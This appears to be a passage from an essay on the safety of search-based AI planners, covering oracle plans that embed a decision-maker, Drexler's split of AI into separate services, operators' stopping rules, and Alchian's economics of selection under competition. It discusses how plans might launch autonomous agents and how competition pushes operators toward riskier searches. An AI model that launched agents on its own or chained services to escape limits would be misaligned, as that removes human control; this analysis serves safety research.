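A longer comment on the goal-directedness conversation explains why such plans may be hard to avoid. A plan for a long project cannot list a response to every surprise, so it includes a reasoner, something that looks at what has happened and decides what to do next. The commenter lists four things an oracle could return for a hard task:

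- It finds no plan.
- It runs out of memory or time.
- It returns a plan that requires a reasoner to run during the project.
- It asks for new observations at every step and returns only the next action.

The first two cases are useless, the third requires the reasoner to be safe, and in the fourth the oracle has itself become the agent in charge. The comment adds that a very large amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer, an exception that matters a great deal here. When people can test candidates quickly, they can find out what works without a plan that foresees everything.

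The reasoner in the third case can also be a person. A plan to run the trial and then let the doctors decide needs no new agent, though it is slower. A filter that scores plans only by speed or expected output will rank the automated version higher. If one plan in 1,000 starts an agent and such plans score highest, a search with 3,000 draws returns one of them 95% of the time. Developers can prevent this by restricting the format of the candidates, as in chess, or by rejecting every plan that starts a system that makes its own decisions. The second rule requires someone to recognize such systems, including those that a plan starts only as a side effect.

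### Separate services

Drexler's proposal to divide advanced AI into separate planning, reviewing and execution services addresses persistence because no unit needs to hold the overall goal. A planning service has no remaining goal to protect once it has delivered its plan, and an execution service stops when it has spent its budget. The division also helps with harmful content, since a competing service has an incentive to point out a fault deep in a long plan, provided that the services don't all share the same blind spot.

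The weakness is that separate services can add up to an agent if a program calls them in a loop, even though each call is brief. Similarly, a company can pursue profit for a century even though every employee goes home in the evening and most eventually leave. In Drexler's arrangement, people make the choices that link one call to the next, so its safety depends on who those people are and what they want.

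### Who decides when to stop

The operator of a generate-and-filter search chooses the number of candidates, n, writes the score, sets the stopping rule and decides whether to run the search again. The sampler has no preference about how many candidates it draws. If the system has an unbounded aim, it is most likely in the operator's choices.

A search with a bounded goal can still do very well. In the earlier example with normal quality and a doubling payoff, suppose the operator stops at the first candidate with a quality of at least 8, three standard deviations above average. This takes about 740 draws on average and yields an average payoff of about 317, slightly more than the 310 from the best of 1,000. This is a satisficer's rule with a high threshold, and with an accurate filter it does at least as well as maximizing over a fixed list.

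The most profitable standard depends on the cost of a draw. When a draw costs about 0.08 in the same units as the payoff, the most profitable rule is to stop at a quality of 8. If the cost falls to a tenth of that and nothing else changes, the most profitable standard rises to about 8.7, which takes about 10,000 draws. Since computing keeps getting cheaper, an operator who follows profit will keep raising the standard, and the worst-case chance of a harmful result will rise with the number of draws. An operator who wants a bounded search has to keep to a standard even when a higher one would be more profitable.

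The operator also decides what the score leaves out. A company that scores plans by its own profit will select plans that shift costs onto other people, whether an agent or a sampler produces the plans. Adding those costs to the score would help, but a company that does this may lose business to rivals that leave them out.

### Selection without maximizers

Economists have long asked whether competition forces operators to maximize. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a company cannot use "maximize profits" as a guide to action under uncertainty, because every action has a range of possible outcomes and nobody knows which will happen. Markets still select companies that make a profit and eliminate those that make losses, whatever their managers intended. A company therefore has to make a profit to survive, but it doesn't have to make the maximum profit.

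Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has fuel, and soon the only travellers still moving are those on that road. They were lucky, though an observer might credit them with foresight. If the fuel moves to another road, the pattern of travel changes although no traveller has changed course.

Long success is also weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses that lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Someone who met only those players might attribute their leads to talent.

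In Alchian's account, the economy is itself a generate-and-filter search. Companies are the candidates, profit is the filter, and the economic system discovers success through a "blanketing shotgun process". He does not deny that people plan and pursue goals, but he does deny that selection requires them to. This supports the earlier reply to the case for maximizing agents, that competition selects for a supplier's results and not for how the supplier works internally. He also expected great uncertainty to favour the venturesome and lucky over the careful, which fits fields with convex payoffs.

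Economists disagree about what Alchian's article implies. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read Alchian as showing that companies do not and cannot maximize profits, although markets select the ones that fit best. Econlib's *Armen A. Alchian* instead says that the survivors will be companies whose managers, by luck or by design, came close to maximizing. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) notes that both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximization claim that the article supports them.

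Which reading fits depends on how many companies the market can support. A cautious company can survive with a modest n if the market has room for many profitable companies, but if only the best product sells, it can survive that way only while its rivals also keep n modest. Alchian compares competition to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf.

A simple contest shows how strong this pressure is. Two companies draw candidates from equally good generators and have perfect filters. The company that finds the best candidate wins a market worth P. If they draw n₁ and n₂ candidates, the first company wins with probability n₁/(n₁ + n₂), because every candidate is equally likely to be the best. If each draw costs c and both companies draw P/(4c) candidates, neither can gain by changing its number alone.

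When two companies compete for a market worth $10 million and each draw costs $10, each company draws 250,000 candidates and spends $2.5 million. With ten companies, the total rises from 500,000 draws to 900,000. The contest settles at a finite number of draws, so no company needs a limitless goal, but that number grows whenever the prize grows or draws get cheaper. A company that limits itself to 1,000 draws for safety wins 0.4% of the time against one rival that draws 250,000.

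If both companies limited themselves to 1,000 draws, each would still win half the time, spend only $10,000, and expose the public to far fewer draws. The best candidate would be somewhat worse, which is a loss for customers if quality matters to them beyond who wins. The agreement would also be fragile, because a company that secretly drew 10,000 candidates would win 91% of the time, and its rival could tell little from the finished product about how many candidates it had drawn.
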